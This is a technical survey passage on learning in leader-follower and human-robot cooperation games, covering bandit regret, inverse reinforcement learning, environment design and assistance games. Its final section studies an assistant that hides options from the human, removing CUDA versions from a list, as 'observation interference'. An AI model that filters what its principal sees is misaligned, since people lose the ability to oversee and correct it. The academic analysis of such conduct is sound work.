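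Before the robot knows anything, $\theta\cdot a$ is typically about $1/\sqrt d$. With $d=20$ settings and $k=2$, the reply is then about 0.011 and the reward about 0.0025. The number of rounds needed to detect a signal grows with the inverse square of its size, so with equal noise the robot needs about 20 times fewer rounds if it watches the reply instead of the reward. In general, the reduction is a factor of about $d$, but it disappears if readings of the reply are about $\sqrt d$ times as noisy as readings of the reward.

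The robot can therefore treat the reply as its reward. Both are highest when $a=\theta$, and the true regret is at most $2k/(2k-1)$ times the regret measured in replies. To find good actions, Zhao and colleagues use an algorithm from *Optimal Gradient-based Algorithms for Non-concave Bandit Optimization* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2021). It adds random tilts to the current action, weights each tilt by its result, and moves the action in the direction of the weighted average. The same tilt changes the result more as the action gets closer to $\theta$, so this adaptive learner learns more from each round than one that keeps testing random actions.

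With visible replies, Zhao and colleagues' regret bound is of order $\sqrt{d^{2k-1}T}$, compared with $\sqrt{d^{2k}T}$ without them, so the leader needs $d$ times fewer rounds to guarantee a given average loss. They state the bound for every $k$, but it can't be right for $k=1$, where it would give regret of order $\sqrt{dT}$. The reply is then linear in the settings, and the best possible regret for a linear bandit is of order $d\sqrt T$. Rajaraman and colleagues show that for a reward of degree $p$ the rate is $\sqrt{d^{\max\{2,p\}}T}$ when $\theta$ can have any length up to 1. Degrees 1 and 2 therefore have the same rate, so seeing the replies reduces the number of rounds by a factor of $d$ only when $k\ge 2$.

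If the robot knows that $\theta$ has length 1, the saving comes only from the search for a good starting action. For $k=2$, the reply is the cubic function from the last section, where the search took about 8,000 rounds with 20 settings. Searching with rewards takes about $20^4=160{,}000$ rounds, again leaving out constants and logarithms. After the search, the regret grows by about $d\sqrt T$ in either case. Over a billion rounds, this comes to about 630,000, several times what the replies saved.

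An optimistic learner fails to exploit the information in the expert's replies. Zhao and colleagues note that a standard UCB algorithm that uses only the replies needs about $d^{2k}/\epsilon^2$ rounds to reach an average loss of $\epsilon$, no fewer than a better algorithm would need with only the rewards.

### When an optimistic leader avoids the best lesson

Optimism can fail much more badly than this. Return to the worker who redoes poor setups for a score of 0.9, and let the robot also leave the machine unset. The worker then has to enter the settings by hand. This takes so long that the score is only 0.5, but the robot sees $\theta$. Zhao and colleagues' game makes this precise. The worker chooses both a share $b$ of the robot's setup to redo and a vector $c$ of their own settings, and the reward is

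$$\|a\|\big[(1-b)(\theta\cdot a)+(1-\Delta)(b-\|c\|)\big]+\frac{1-\|a\|}{2}\,(\theta\cdot c).$$

If the robot's vector $a$ has length 1, the worker's settings only lower the score, so the worker chooses $c=0$ and the game is the same as the hard one in the last section. If $a=0$, only the final term remains and the worker replies with $c=\theta$. The robot loses half a point in that round and, if the reply is noiseless, can earn the maximum of 1 in every later round.

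An optimistic robot never does this. Whatever $\theta$ is, the reward after a setup $a$ is at most $(1+\|a\|)/2$, which is 0.5 for the unset machine and below 1 for every vector shorter than 1. A vector of length 1 could earn 1 if it equaled $\theta$, so the robot tries only vectors of length 1 as long as some ideal vector of that length fits the evidence. With 20 settings, it avoids losing half a point on the unset machine but loses at least 3.6 million points in the search of at least 36 million tries described in the last section.

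UCB works well in an ordinary bandit problem because an action's reward is the only source of information about that action. If an action looks promising, either it is good or trying it corrects the overestimate. But UCB doesn't account for anything else the action might reveal. Here the robot already knows that leaving the machine unset earns too little, so an optimistic rule gives it no reason to try that.

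A better rule would count information as part of an action's value. *The Statistical Complexity of Interactive Decision Making* introduces a general measure of this trade-off, the decision-estimation coefficient. In the notation used here, it is

$$\min_p\ \max_h\ \mathbb E_{a\sim p}\Big[\bar h(a_h)-\bar h(a)-\gamma\,D_a(h,\hat h)\Big].$$

The learner chooses probabilities $p$ for its actions, and the maximum is over the reward functions $h$ that might be true. The first two terms are the loss from taking $a$ instead of $a_h$, the best action under $h$. $D_a(h,\hat h)$ measures the difference between what the learner would expect to observe after $a$ under $h$ and under its current estimate $\hat h$, and $\gamma$ sets how much that information counts. An action with a low reward can therefore be worth taking if it would show that the estimate is wrong.

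Nearly all full-length setups give $D_a=0$ for the robot, while the unset machine gives a large $D_a$ for any wrong estimate. The robot should therefore leave the machine unset with a small probability. If that probability is 1% in each round, the robot would learn $\theta$ after 100 rounds on average, having lost about ten points.

*Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) calls this approach the Estimation-to-Decisions principle. The same coefficient limits how well any algorithm can do and determines how much the learner should explore. Since the observations can include the follower's reply as well as the reward, the approach partly provides the general design that Zhao and colleagues were looking for.

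Rajaraman and colleagues note that the resulting bounds usually have the right dependence on $T$ but can be loose in $d$. For games like the polynomial one, they prove that no algorithm can achieve the best rate if its guarantee treats the estimation step as a black box. *Tight Guarantees for Interactive Decision Making with the Decision-Estimation Coefficient* (2023) tightens the general bounds, but its upper and lower bounds still differ by the cost of estimation. That cost still has to be bounded for large families of reward functions, and jumps in the expert's replies may cause the same trouble there as they do for confidence sets.

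*Online Inverse Linear Optimization* (2025) gives a general method for learning from one kind of reply, in which an agent chooses among options the learner can see to maximise a linear objective the learner doesn't know. Its algorithm learns from these choices with regret of order $n\ln T$ over $T$ rounds, where $n$ is the number of unknown weights, and the guarantee weakens only gradually if the agent makes mistakes. But the method doesn't use rewards, so it leaves open how to combine them with evidence from the agent's choices.

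### What makes a reply informative

The table compares the leader's regret with and without visible replies. $d$ is the number of settings. The bounds omit constants and, except in the second row, logarithms. Bounds that depend on $\Delta$ are for the worst case.

| Game | Expert's reply | Regret if the leader sees replies | Regret if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worker redoes poor setups | all or nothing | at least $T^{(d-4)/(d-2)}$ | at least $T^{(d-4)/(d-2)}$ |
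| Same goal, two machines | $\theta$ | $(d+\log T)\log T$ | $d\sqrt T$ |
| Similar goals, small angle | $\theta_b$ | $d\sqrt T$ | at least $T^{(d-4)/(d-2)}$ |
| Similar goals, larger angle | $\theta_b$ | at most $(C_\zeta^{\,d}T^{d+1})^{1/(d+2)}$ | at most $T^{(d+1)/(d+2)}$ |
| Polynomial, $k\ge2$ | $(\theta\cdot a)^{2k-1}$ | at most $\sqrt{d^{2k-1}T}$ | $\sqrt{d^{2k}T}$ |
| Machine may be left unset | $\theta$, if unset | 0.5 in total, if noiseless (an optimistic leader does as badly as in the first row) | at least $T^{(d-4)/(d-2)}$ |

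A reply to an action is informative if reward functions that call for different leader actions would also have produced different replies. When the worker redoes poor setups, its reply to a given setup would be the same under almost every possible $\theta$. With two identical machines, its reply to any setup would be different under each $\theta$. In the last game, the reply differs under each $\theta$ if the leader leaves the machine unset, but not if it chooses a full-length setup, so the leader has to choose an action that makes the reply informative.

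A reply can teach the leader even if it doesn't depend on what the leader did. With two identical machines, the worker ignores the robot's settings, but the reply contains everything the robot needs because the same $\theta$ determines the best settings for both. The worker who redoes poor setups does respond to each one, but the response shows only whether the setup beats 0.9. *Finite and Corruption-Robust Regret Bounds in Online Inverse Linear Optimization* (2026) notes a related limit, that optimal choices can't accurately reveal parts of the goal that don't affect the choice. If the robot's ideal settings were unrelated to the worker's, knowing $\theta_b$ exactly wouldn't shorten the robot's search for $\theta_a$.

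## Inferring the goal when the leader never sees a reward

A leader that never sees a reward can learn only from the follower's behaviour. The standard approach is inverse reinforcement learning, which assumes the behaviour is good and looks for a reward function that explains it. For example, if a person walks past two open doors and enters a third, they probably value the third room more.

Many reward functions explain the same behaviour. If every room gives the same reward, every walk is equally good, so that reward function fits any behaviour. Doubling all the rewards, or adding the same amount to each, also leaves the best behaviour unchanged. Most learners that infer rewards from behaviour watch an expert in one fixed environment, so they can do little about this ambiguity. A leader can reduce it because its actions change the follower's options.

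### The leader as a designer of environments

In Kleine Büning and colleagues' maze example, the leader unlocks doors for a follower without knowing the follower's target. The unknown reward function over states is $r$. The leader commits to a policy $\pi^1$ at the start of each episode, and the follower responds with a policy $\pi^2$. After the episode, the leader sees either all of $\pi^2$ or only the states and actions that occurred.

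The follower simply tries to earn reward. It doesn't act to teach the leader, as it might in cooperative inverse reinforcement learning.

Once the leader has committed, the follower can treat the leader's actions as part of the environment. If the follower takes action $b$ in state $s$, the next state is $s'$ with probability

$$\mathcal P_{\pi^1}(s'|s,b)=\sum_a \pi^1(a|s)\,\mathcal P(s'|s,a,b).$$

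These probabilities define an ordinary decision process for a single agent. In the maze, each leader policy amounts to a different layout.

This works only if the follower knows the leader's policy before responding. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) states that an agent is not a leader if the follower can't observe its policy. Kleine Büning and colleagues leave for future work the case where the follower sees only the leader's actions as they happen.

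### Which goals fit the responses

Suppose the leader sees the follower's whole policy and knows that it is optimal. Let $\mathcal P_{\pi^1,\pi^2}$ be the matrix of transition probabilities under both policies, and let $\gamma$ be the discount factor, by which the value of a reward shrinks with each step of delay. If the reward function is $r$, the value of each state is

$$V=(I-\gamma \mathcal P_{\pi^1,\pi^2})^{-1}r.$$

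The reward function is consistent with the response if and only if, for every follower action $b$,

$$(\mathcal P_{\pi^1,\pi^2}-\mathcal P_{\pi^1,b})\,V\ge 0$$

in every state. In other words, the follower couldn't have reached better states on average by switching to $b$. Ng and Russell derived this condition in 2000 for a single agent. Kleine Büning and colleagues apply it to every episode, so each response can rule out more reward functions.

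For a small example, take a hall with three locked rooms, A, B and C, one of which pays 1 per step while the others pay nothing. The leader can unlock two doors per episode. The follower enters one of the open rooms and stays there. With $\gamma=0.9$, a room that pays $r$ per step is worth $r/(1-0.9)=10r$. The table shows the value of the room the follower entered minus the value of the other open room, for each possible target:

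| Target | A and B open, follower enters A | A and C open, follower enters C |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | −10 |
| B | −10 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 10 |

A negative number for a room means that room isn't the target. After the episode with A and B open, the target could still be A or C. C remains possible because a follower that can't reach it has no reason to prefer either open room. The episode with A and C open then rules out A.

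### What a single response can reveal

If all three rooms may give different rewards, the follower's choices between rooms reveal only their order. To learn how much better one room is than another, the leader has to offer gambles. Suppose B is worth 0, C is worth 1 and A is worth an unknown amount $x$ in between. The leader builds a maze in which the follower can either enter A or take a passage that leads to C with probability $p$ and to B otherwise. If the follower enters A, $x$ is at least $p$. If it takes the passage, $x$ is at most $p$. By always setting $p$ to the middle of the remaining range, the leader can find $x$ to within 0.001 in ten episodes.

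Kleine Büning and colleagues prove that one episode can be enough to infer the reward function. If the follower responds optimally and the leader can create any transition probabilities, there is always an environment in which one optimal response identifies the reward function except for its scale and an added constant.

The proof works by making the follower indifferent. In the example, the leader would set $p=x$ and offer the same choice in two places, listing A first in one and the gamble first in the other. If the follower takes the first option in both places, then $x\ge p$ and $x\le p$, so $x=p$.

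But the leader can't set $p=x$ without already knowing $x$. Kleine Büning and colleagues therefore use the theorem to show that a leader can test a guess about the reward function in a single episode. This test depends on how the follower breaks ties. If the follower enters A in both places, the leader learns only that $x\ge p$ and may reject a correct guess, a case their proof omits. They also note that letting the leader create any environment is a very strong assumption, and that a leader can cooperate perfectly without knowing the whole reward function.

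### Learning while cooperating

Their algorithm needs much less control over the environment. After each response, the leader adds the new inequalities to its list and uses linear programming to find a reward function that satisfies them all, drawing the objective at random to vary which one it finds. It then computes the best joint policy for this reward function and commits to its own part. If the guessed reward function is right, the follower's best response completes the optimal joint policy.

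The leader acts on each guess as if it were true, so it discovers a mistake only when the follower does something inconsistent with the guess. Kleine Büning and colleagues therefore need an identifiability assumption. It requires that whenever a wrong guess leads to a policy that is not optimal for the team, at least one of the follower's optimal responses to that policy would be suboptimal if the guess were true. If this holds and the follower breaks ties at random, the leader's average regret goes to zero with probability 1.

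Suppose the target in the hall is C, but the leader guesses A and opens A and B. The follower is indifferent between the two, so half the time it enters B, which refutes the guess.

The assumption fails if the leader can open A with B or B with C, but never A with C. Suppose A gives a reward of 1, C gives 2 and B gives nothing. The follower enters A in one layout and C in the other, and would do the same if the rewards for A and C were swapped. Since the leader never sees a choice between A and C, it can't learn which layout is better, and every episode in the worse layout loses half the possible reward. The assembly bench has the same problem when the robot can't see the inspector's verdicts.

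When the assumption holds, the proof implies that the leader makes only finitely many mistakes. The proof groups reward functions by the follower responses they imply for each leader policy. Each time a wrong guess leads to a poor policy, there is some chance that the follower's response rules out a whole group. The number of groups is finite but can be so large that this argument doesn't show that learning is fast. In the maze from Kleine Büning and colleagues' experiments, the leader alone has about $10^{305}$ deterministic policies. They leave open how regret grows with the number of episodes, and expect the answer to depend on how much the leader can affect the transitions.

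### A follower that makes mistakes

If the follower sometimes errs, a single wrong turn could rule out the true reward function. Kleine Büning and colleagues therefore also consider a Boltzmann-rational follower, which is a common form of quantal response. It chooses action $b$ in state $s$ with probability

$$\pi^2(b\,|\,s,\pi^1)\propto \exp\big(\beta\,Q^*_{\pi^1}(s,b)\big),$$

where $Q^*_{\pi^1}(s,b)$ is the value of taking $b$ and acting optimally afterwards. With $\beta=0$ the follower acts at random, and as $\beta$ grows it approaches a best response. With $\beta=10$ and two actions, the follower picks the better one 73% of the time if their values differ by 0.1, and 99.3% of the time if they differ by 0.5.

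The leader now keeps a probability for each reward function instead of ruling any out. Suppose it gives A and C a 50% chance each of being the target. It knows that the follower enters the target room 90% of the time when that room is open, and picks an open room at random when it is closed. If the leader opens A and C and the follower enters C, the probability that C is the target rises to 90%. A second visit to C raises it to 98.8%. If the leader opens A and B instead, a visit to B raises the probability of C to 83% and a visit to A lowers it to 36%. When C is the target, opening A and C provides about 3.4 times as much evidence per episode on average as opening A and B, measured in log odds.

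In larger problems, the leader can't list every reward function. The Bayesian algorithm of Kleine Büning and colleagues draws samples of $r$ and $\beta$ from the distribution that the observed actions imply. It then averages the samples and commits to an approximately optimal policy for those averages.

Planning is also harder with a follower that errs, even for a leader that knows the rewards. Suppose the follower starts at a fork. On the left is a room worth 1. On the right is a passage to a room worth 0.5, and the leader decides whether its door is open. For a follower with $\beta=3$, ignoring discounting:

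| Leader's commitment | Follower turns right | Value from the fork | Value from the passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Door open | 18% | 0.91 | 0.5 |
| Door shut | 5% | 0.95 | 0 |

Opening the door is better if the follower is already in the passage, but it tempts the follower to go there. A leader that starts at the fork should therefore commit to keeping the door shut. Kleine Büning and colleagues prove that the best commitment can depend on the starting state whenever the follower's choice probabilities are proportional to a strictly increasing function of the values. The best commitment can also depend on the starting state when the follower errs at random with a fixed probability, because it plans as if it won't make mistakes later.

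This is a problem for standard planning methods, which work backwards from later states and would open the door. Kleine Büning and colleagues still work backwards, but keep separate estimates of what the pair will actually earn and what the follower expects to earn. In their tests, a leader using this approximation earned more than one that played its part of the team optimum. The advantage was largest for the least rational followers and almost disappeared at $\beta=20$.

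### Experiments in mazes and random environments

In their main experiment, the two agents move a cart through a 7 × 7 grid whose doors are all locked. At each step the leader unlocks two of the four doors around the cart, and the follower tries to move it through one. The move succeeds 80% of the time, and otherwise the cart goes to a random neighbouring cell. Three rewards, worth 1, 2 and 3, disappear once collected, and only the follower knows where they are. The 49 positions and 8 combinations of remaining rewards give 392 states. Kleine Büning and colleagues also generated random decision processes with 200 states and four actions per agent.

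The experiments compared the interactive leader with a baseline learner that saw the follower respond only to the leader's initial, random policy. When the follower was optimal and its whole policy was visible, the interactive leader's regret per episode, averaged over five runs, fell well below the baseline's after a few episodes. More data of the same kind wouldn't have helped the baseline much, since an optimal follower always responds to the same policy in the same way, except when breaking ties.

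When the follower was error-prone ($\beta=10$, a value the leader wasn't told), the leader saw only what happened in episodes of about ten steps. The baseline now received a new episode from the same environment each time, and it also improved. But over ten runs, the interactive leader again learned much more than the baseline from the same number of episodes.

The leader in these experiments always played what looked best under its current estimate and never chose a layout just to gain information. The follower faced a new environment whenever that estimate changed. In *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2022) instead choose environments to learn about the reward. Their learner doesn't have to collect reward while it learns. It picks the environment where the best policy under its current beliefs would fall furthest short of a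 policy chosen with knowledge of the reward.

In a maze with three goals and several strips of lava, their learner located all three goals after watching the expert walk twice through each of three layouts. A learner that watched the expert in a fixed maze found only the nearest goal, because the expert had no reason to go further. Random mazes also failed to reveal all the goals, and some were impossible to solve.

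The benefit was less consistent in simulated control tasks. Each learner saw 50 demonstrations, and the researchers then tested the inferred rewards in new environments. On this scale, 100 is the expert's performance and 0 is that of a random policy:

| Task | Chosen environments | Random environments | One environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous maze | 71 | 53 | 52 |
| Hopper | 52 | 56 | 34 |
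| HalfCheetah | 35 | 40 | 16 |
| Swimmer | 69 | 53 | 44 |

In Hopper and HalfCheetah, varying the environment helped, but choosing the variations carefully was no better than picking them at random. In Swimmer, a program that copied the expert's actions without inferring any reward scored 130.

### Choosing actions for what they reveal

A leader can also provoke informative replies from a follower that has a separate reward. *Active Inverse Learning in Stackelberg Trajectory Games* (Ward, Yu and colleagues, 2023) gives the leader a short list of hypotheses about the follower's objective. The leader then moves so that even the two most similar hypotheses predict clearly different trajectories. In simulations where a follower pursued one of three rovers, the leader identified the target rover faster this way than by moving randomly.

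If the unknown is a set of weights instead of a short list, the leader can use Fisher information, which measures how strongly the probabilities of the replies depend on small changes in the weights. Chen, Lei and colleagues (2025) prove in *Active Inverse Methods in Stackelberg Games with Bounded Rationality* that a leader using this measure eventually learns the true weights, and its error in the long run shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$, where $n$ is the number of rounds. They give no guarantee for a limited number of rounds.

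*Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi, 2026) provides such a guarantee for single-round games. The leader knows its own reward and commits to probabilities for its actions. The follower's reward is a weighted sum of $d$ known features, and the follower responds by quantal response with a known parameter $\eta$, which corresponds to $\beta$. After a warm-up period, the leader repeatedly chooses the policy that would add the most Fisher information to what it already has. After $K$ further rounds, the policy it recommends loses about $\sqrt{d/K}$ on average, up to logarithmic factors. No algorithm can improve on this rate in the worst case.

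They also show that a leader that never changes its policy may learn nothing useful. In one of their examples, the follower prefers reply 1 after action 1 and reply 2 after action 2. In a second game, these preferences are reversed. A leader that always chooses its action by tossing a fair coin sees the same replies in both games, because the follower sees only the probabilities and finds both replies equally good. If the leader wants reply 1, it should take action 1 in the first game and action 2 in the second, but it can't work out which game it is in from the replies to its coin tosses, however many it observes.

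Not all of these results carry over to a shared reward. The twin games become harmless if the leader receives the follower's reward, because both of the leader's actions are then equally good in both games. But a fixed policy can still keep a team from learning what it needs to know. For example, a leader that always opens A and B never learns about C.

The lower bound carries over when the leader earns the same reward as the follower. In the game used to prove it, the follower gains a small amount by joining in after one unknown leader action and nothing after any other. The leader still has to find that action, so the same proof shows that the leader loses at least $\sqrt{d/K}/(16\eta)$ on average in the worst case.

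The guarantee that the leader will do well relies on the leader knowing its own reward, so it does not carry over in general. On the bench, the leader can learn from replies how much better screws are than glue on the left, and how much better glue is than screws on the right. But adding 0.3 to both values on the left could change which fixture is best without changing any reply, so the leader cannot detect this change whatever policies it chooses.

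The guarantee can be restored if the features link the leader's actions to the follower's. With two identical machines, where the score is $\theta\cdot(a+b)$, the follower's preferences among its own settings depend on every weight that the leader needs. The same estimates should then make the team's loss shrink in proportion to $1/\sqrt K$, with a constant that depends on how clearly the follower's replies reflect each weight.

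Another weakness is that the warm-up period grows exponentially with $\eta$ and the size of the weights. Bergerault and colleagues tested their method in a simulation of patrols and poachers in Lobéké National Park in Cameroon, with 23 patrol routes, 23 poaching targets and three features. For these values, the formula gives a warm-up of nearly 100,000 rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms. In practice, the leader learned from only 1,600 poacher actions, and skipping the warm-up made little difference.

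They name multi-step games as an open problem, so the question Kleine Büning and colleagues left about the regret rate also remains open.

### Weak influence and wrong assumptions

A leader with little influence over the transitions can't create very different environments, but it can't do much harm either. Kleine Büning and colleagues define this influence, $\delta$, as the largest change in next-state probabilities, summed over all next states, that the leader can cause by switching its action. With rewards between 0 and 1 and $\gamma=0.9$, a short calculation shows that the leader loses at most $45\delta$ per episode if the follower is optimal. If $\delta=0.01$, that is at most 0.45, compared with a maximum possible reward of 10.

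A leader with a lot of influence over the reward can be worse off if the follower has none. The follower's actions then reveal nothing about the reward, but the leader's choices still determine how much of it the team receives.

Errors in the leader's model of the follower can also hurt performance, though misjudging $\beta$ alone doesn't necessarily do so. The follower's choices depend on $\beta$ multiplied by the reward, so a leader that assumes twice the true $\beta$ will infer rewards half as large, if it hasn't fixed their scale. It will still predict the same behaviour and choose the same policy.

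A more serious mistake is to assume that the follower errs less often when more is at stake. Suppose B is worth 0, A is worth 0.9 and C is worth 1, and the follower enters the better of two open rooms 90% of the time, however much better it is. A leader that assumes Boltzmann errors sees the follower choose A over B as often as C over A, and concludes that A's value is halfway between the other two. It would then give up a guaranteed visit to A for a 70% chance of C and a 30% chance of B, which lowers the expected reward from 0.9 to 0.7. The leader could discover the error by opening B and C together. It would expect the follower to enter C 98.8% of the time, but the follower would do so only 90% of the time.

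## Followers that plan ahead: teaching the leader or steering it

A worker who expected to share the bench with the robot for years, unlike a myopic one, might leave some poor setups alone, accepting bad pieces now so that the robot becomes a better partner later. A short calculation shows when this is worthwhile. It is derived from Zhao and colleagues' reward function but is not a result from their paper.

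### The price of a lesson

When the worker leaves the setup alone ($b=0$), the score is linear in the robot's settings, so 20 noiseless lessons, one per setting, reveal the ideal vector $\theta$. The lesson on setting $i$ scores $\theta_i$ instead of the 0.9 that the worker would get by redoing the setup. Together, the lessons cost

$$\sum_{i=1}^{20}(0.9-\theta_i)=18-\sum_i\theta_i.$$

The entries of a vector of length 1 add up to at most $\sqrt{20}\approx4.5$ in either direction, so the cost is between 13.5 and 22.5 points. From then on the robot scores 1 instead of 0.9, and 180 rounds pay back a cost of 18. The next table measures losses against perfect settings and compares the lessons with a random search alongside a myopic worker:

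| Settings | Average loss from lessons | Average loss from random search |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 0.7 |
| 5 | 5 | 14 |
| 10 | 10 | 1,250 |
| 20 | 20 | 7.2 million |

Teaching the leader loses more reward than it saves when there are two settings, but with 20 it reduces the loss from exponential to linear in the number of settings.

The robot needs more lessons when scores are noisy. Suppose the noise in each score has a standard deviation of 0.5, and the robot tries each setting 50 times. Its estimate of $\theta$, rescaled to length 1, then scores about 0.05 below the best possible on average, and it beats the worker's 0.9 more than 99% of the time. Once it beats the worker's score, the worker's best response is to leave the setup alone anyway, so the robot can keep learning during normal work. The pair loses about 900 points over the 1,000 lessons and recovers them within about 18,000 rounds.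 With $d$ settings, the number of lessons needed and the points lost both grow as $d^2$ when there is noise, compared with $d$ when there is none.

Leaving only 1% of each setup alone reduces the total points lost only when there is no noise. In that case the robot can see $b$ and correct for it, and the worker loses only 0.18 points over 20 lessons. With noise, the signal is 100 times weaker, so the robot needs 10,000 times as many lessons and the total loss is 100 times higher.

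Deliberately bad replies can help even at the original bench, where the robot only chooses between left and right. Suppose the worker knows the pass rates and the robot runs UCB1 on the inspector's verdicts. If the worker always best-responds, the right-hand fixture passes 60% of parts, 30 percentage points less than the left. If the worker uses screws on the right, it passes 50%, and the gap grows to 40 points. UCB1 tries a bad action roughly $2\ln T/\Delta^2$ times in $T$ rounds, where $\Delta$ is the gap. Over a million rounds, the robot therefore goes right about 173 times instead of 307. Each of those choices loses more, but the total loss falls by a quarter, from about 92 parts to 69.

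### What the robot has to know

The 20 lessons work only if the robot recognises them. A robot that assumes every reply is a best response would infer from $b=0$ that its setup scores at least 0.9. It would conclude that $\theta_1\ge0.9$ after the first lesson and that $\theta_2\ge0.9$ after the second, which can't both be true of a vector of length 1. The robot has to accept that the worker sometimes replies badly on purpose, and read the score as $\theta\cdot a$ whenever it sees $b=0$. If it can't see $b$, the two must agree on a timetable for the lessons, or the robot has to guess from the scores which rounds were lessons.

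The robot also has to vary its setup during the lessons. If it repeats one setup, it learns a single number and the worker has wasted the other rounds. A worker who doesn't know the robot's algorithm could plan to stop after 1,000 lessons if the robot hasn't improved. This limits the loss but doesn't guarantee that the robot learns anything.

### A human who knows the reward and a robot that doesn't

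*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models human-robot cooperation as a game in which teaching is part of optimal play. The human and the robot receive the same reward, which depends on a parameter $\theta$. Only the human knows $\theta$, though both know how likely each value is. At each step they act at the same time, then see what the other did. Nobody has to tell the human to teach or the robot to learn, because both earn more if the robot finds out what $\theta$ is.

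To study demonstrations, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a version of the game in which the agents take turns and the human can go first. When the human does, the leader knows the reward and the follower has to learn it. On the assembly bench, by contrast, the robot moves first and the expert replies.

In their example, the human wants paperclips and staples. A paperclip is worth $\theta$ and a staple $1-\theta$, with $\theta$ equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The human makes two paperclips, two staples, or one of each. The robot sees this choice and then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each.

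Suppose $\theta=0.49$. A human who ignores the robot makes two staples, worth 1.02. The robot infers that $\theta$ is somewhere below 0.5 and makes 90 staples, worth 45.9. If the human makes one of each instead, the pair is worth 1, but the robot concludes that the human values both equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50. The human gives up 0.02, and the team gains about 4.1 overall.

The human should do this whenever $\theta$ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or about 11% of the time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use the example to prove that the best demonstration is not always the best performance, even when the robot expects an expert performance. Averaged across all values of $\theta$, the team's expected reward rises only slightly, from 69 to about 69.3.

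The benefit was clearer in their navigation experiment. A simulated human steered a robot around a grid for half the available time, and the robot then had to collect reward on its own from a random starting point. An expert demonstration went straight to the most rewarding area and stayed there. An instructive one also visited other rewarding areas, by choosing the path $\tau$ that maximised

$$\phi(\tau)\cdot\theta-\eta\,\|\phi_\theta-\phi(\tau)\|^2.$$

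Here $\phi(\tau)$ is the feature count along the path, $\phi_\theta$ is the average count the robot would expect from someone with reward parameter $\theta$, and $\eta$ sets how much the human cares about teaching. Across 500 random reward functions, with either three or ten features, the robot had lower regret after instructive demonstrations.

In a follow-up, the robot learned best when it expected a moderately error-prone human. A robot that expects random behaviour learns nothing from any path, and if it expects perfect behaviour, many reward functions explain the same path, so the human cannot show it which one is right.

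Finding the best pair of policies is easier than in most games with private information, because only $\theta$ is hidden from the robot. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use the common information approach to reduce the game to a problem for one decision-maker who can't see $\theta$. To act optimally, the robot needs to remember only the current state and its probabilities for $\theta$. But this solution assumes that, before the human learns $\theta$, the human and robot can agree on how to act and interpret each other. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call it clearly infeasible to program a person this way.

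### Teaching that costs nothing

In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026) look for games in which the human can teach the robot without giving up any reward. At each step the human acts first and the robot sees that action before acting, so the human is again an informed leader.

In their example, two blocks already stand one on top of the other, and each agent adds one more. The human wants either a wide shape, which needs both new blocks at the side, or a tall one, which needs one at the side and one on top. A correct block earns 1 and a wrong one loses 1:

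| Human's block, then robot's | Human wants wide | Human wants tall |
|---|---|---|
| side, side | 2 | 0 |
| side, top | 0 | 2 |
| top, side | 0 | 2 |
| top, top | −2 | 0 |

Suppose the robot initially gives the wide shape a 20% chance. Standard inverse reinforcement learning treats the human as someone working alone, who would always start at the side for the wide shape but could start with either block for the tall one. If the human puts a block at the side, the probability of "wide" rises only to one third, so the robot completes the tall shape. The robot also completes the tall shape if the human starts on top, so a human who wants the wide shape can't get it.

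The same thing happens whenever the robot's initial probability $p$ for the wide shape is below one third. After a side block, that probability rises to at most $2p/(1+p)$, no matter how rational the robot assumes the human to be.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's robot interprets the human's choice of block as coming from a more strategic person, one who considers how a literal-minded robot would likely reply. That imagined robot learns as just described but sometimes errs.

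With moderate errors ($\beta=1$), the literal-minded robot follows a side block with another side block 34% of the time, and a top block with another top block 12% of the time. A strategic human who wants the tall shape expects a reward of 1.76 from starting on top and 1.32 from starting at the side. One who wants the wide shape expects −0.24 from starting on top and 0.68 from starting at the side. The human therefore now starts on top for the tall shape and at the side for the wide one, so the robot can infer from the first block which shape to build.

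They prove that this reasoning leads to an optimal equilibrium if every goal has its own signals and each signal is part of a best joint plan for that goal. The block game qualifies because someone who wants the tall shape loses nothing by starting on top, but the worker's lessons at the bench do not, because each one loses about 0.9 points. The algorithm checks both conditions for a given state and reports failure if either is false.

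In their experiments, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac computed the robot's beliefs in the block game across a range of starting probabilities and assumed levels of human rationality. The literal-minded robot stayed below its ceiling, while the other robot approached certainty as the assumed rationality increased. These results confirm the mathematics in one small game but don't show that people would use the signals.

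If people don't use the signals, the strategic robot can do worse than the literal-minded one. Suppose again that 20% of people want the wide shape, and that everyone acts as if working alone. Half of those who want the tall shape start at the side, and the strategic robot builds the wrong shape for them, so it fails 40% of the time. The literal-minded robot fails only the 20% who want the wide shape. The strategic robot fails less often only if more than half of people use the signals. Its advantage is that anyone who learns the convention can get either shape, and in this sense Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call it corrigible.

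The signals also depend on how often the imagined robot errs. If it rarely errs ($\beta=10$), it almost always completes the tall shape whatever the human does, and the human's preference between the two opening moves shrinks from 0.44 to about 0.0025. To start on top 99% of the time when aiming for the tall shape, the human would then need a $\beta$ of their own of about 1,800 instead of about 10.

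### When a helpful assistant hides information

An agent that shares the human's goal may have reason to show the human less. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) extends the human-robot game to settings where neither agent sees everything. It defines an assistant's action as interfering with observation if another action would have had the same effects and reward but shown the human more.

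In one example, the human asks a computer for a list of available versions of CUDA, a software package, and picks one to install. Only the assistant knows which versions are compatible with the rest of the system. It can't send a message, but it can remove entries from the list before the human sees it. If six versions are available and two are compatible, a human who sees all six picks a compatible one a third of the time. If the assistant removes the four incompatible ones, the human always succeeds. Every optimal pair of policies in this game involves removing entries.

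This is consistent with the standard result that extra information never hurts a lone decision-maker, because a human who knows the assistant's policy learns more from the short list, where every version works, than from the full one. Emmons and colleagues prove that some optimal pair of policies always avoids interference if it is judged by the whole policy instead of by single actions. The assistant also doesn't need interfering actions if it has no private information, or if it can send the human unlimited messages without penalty.

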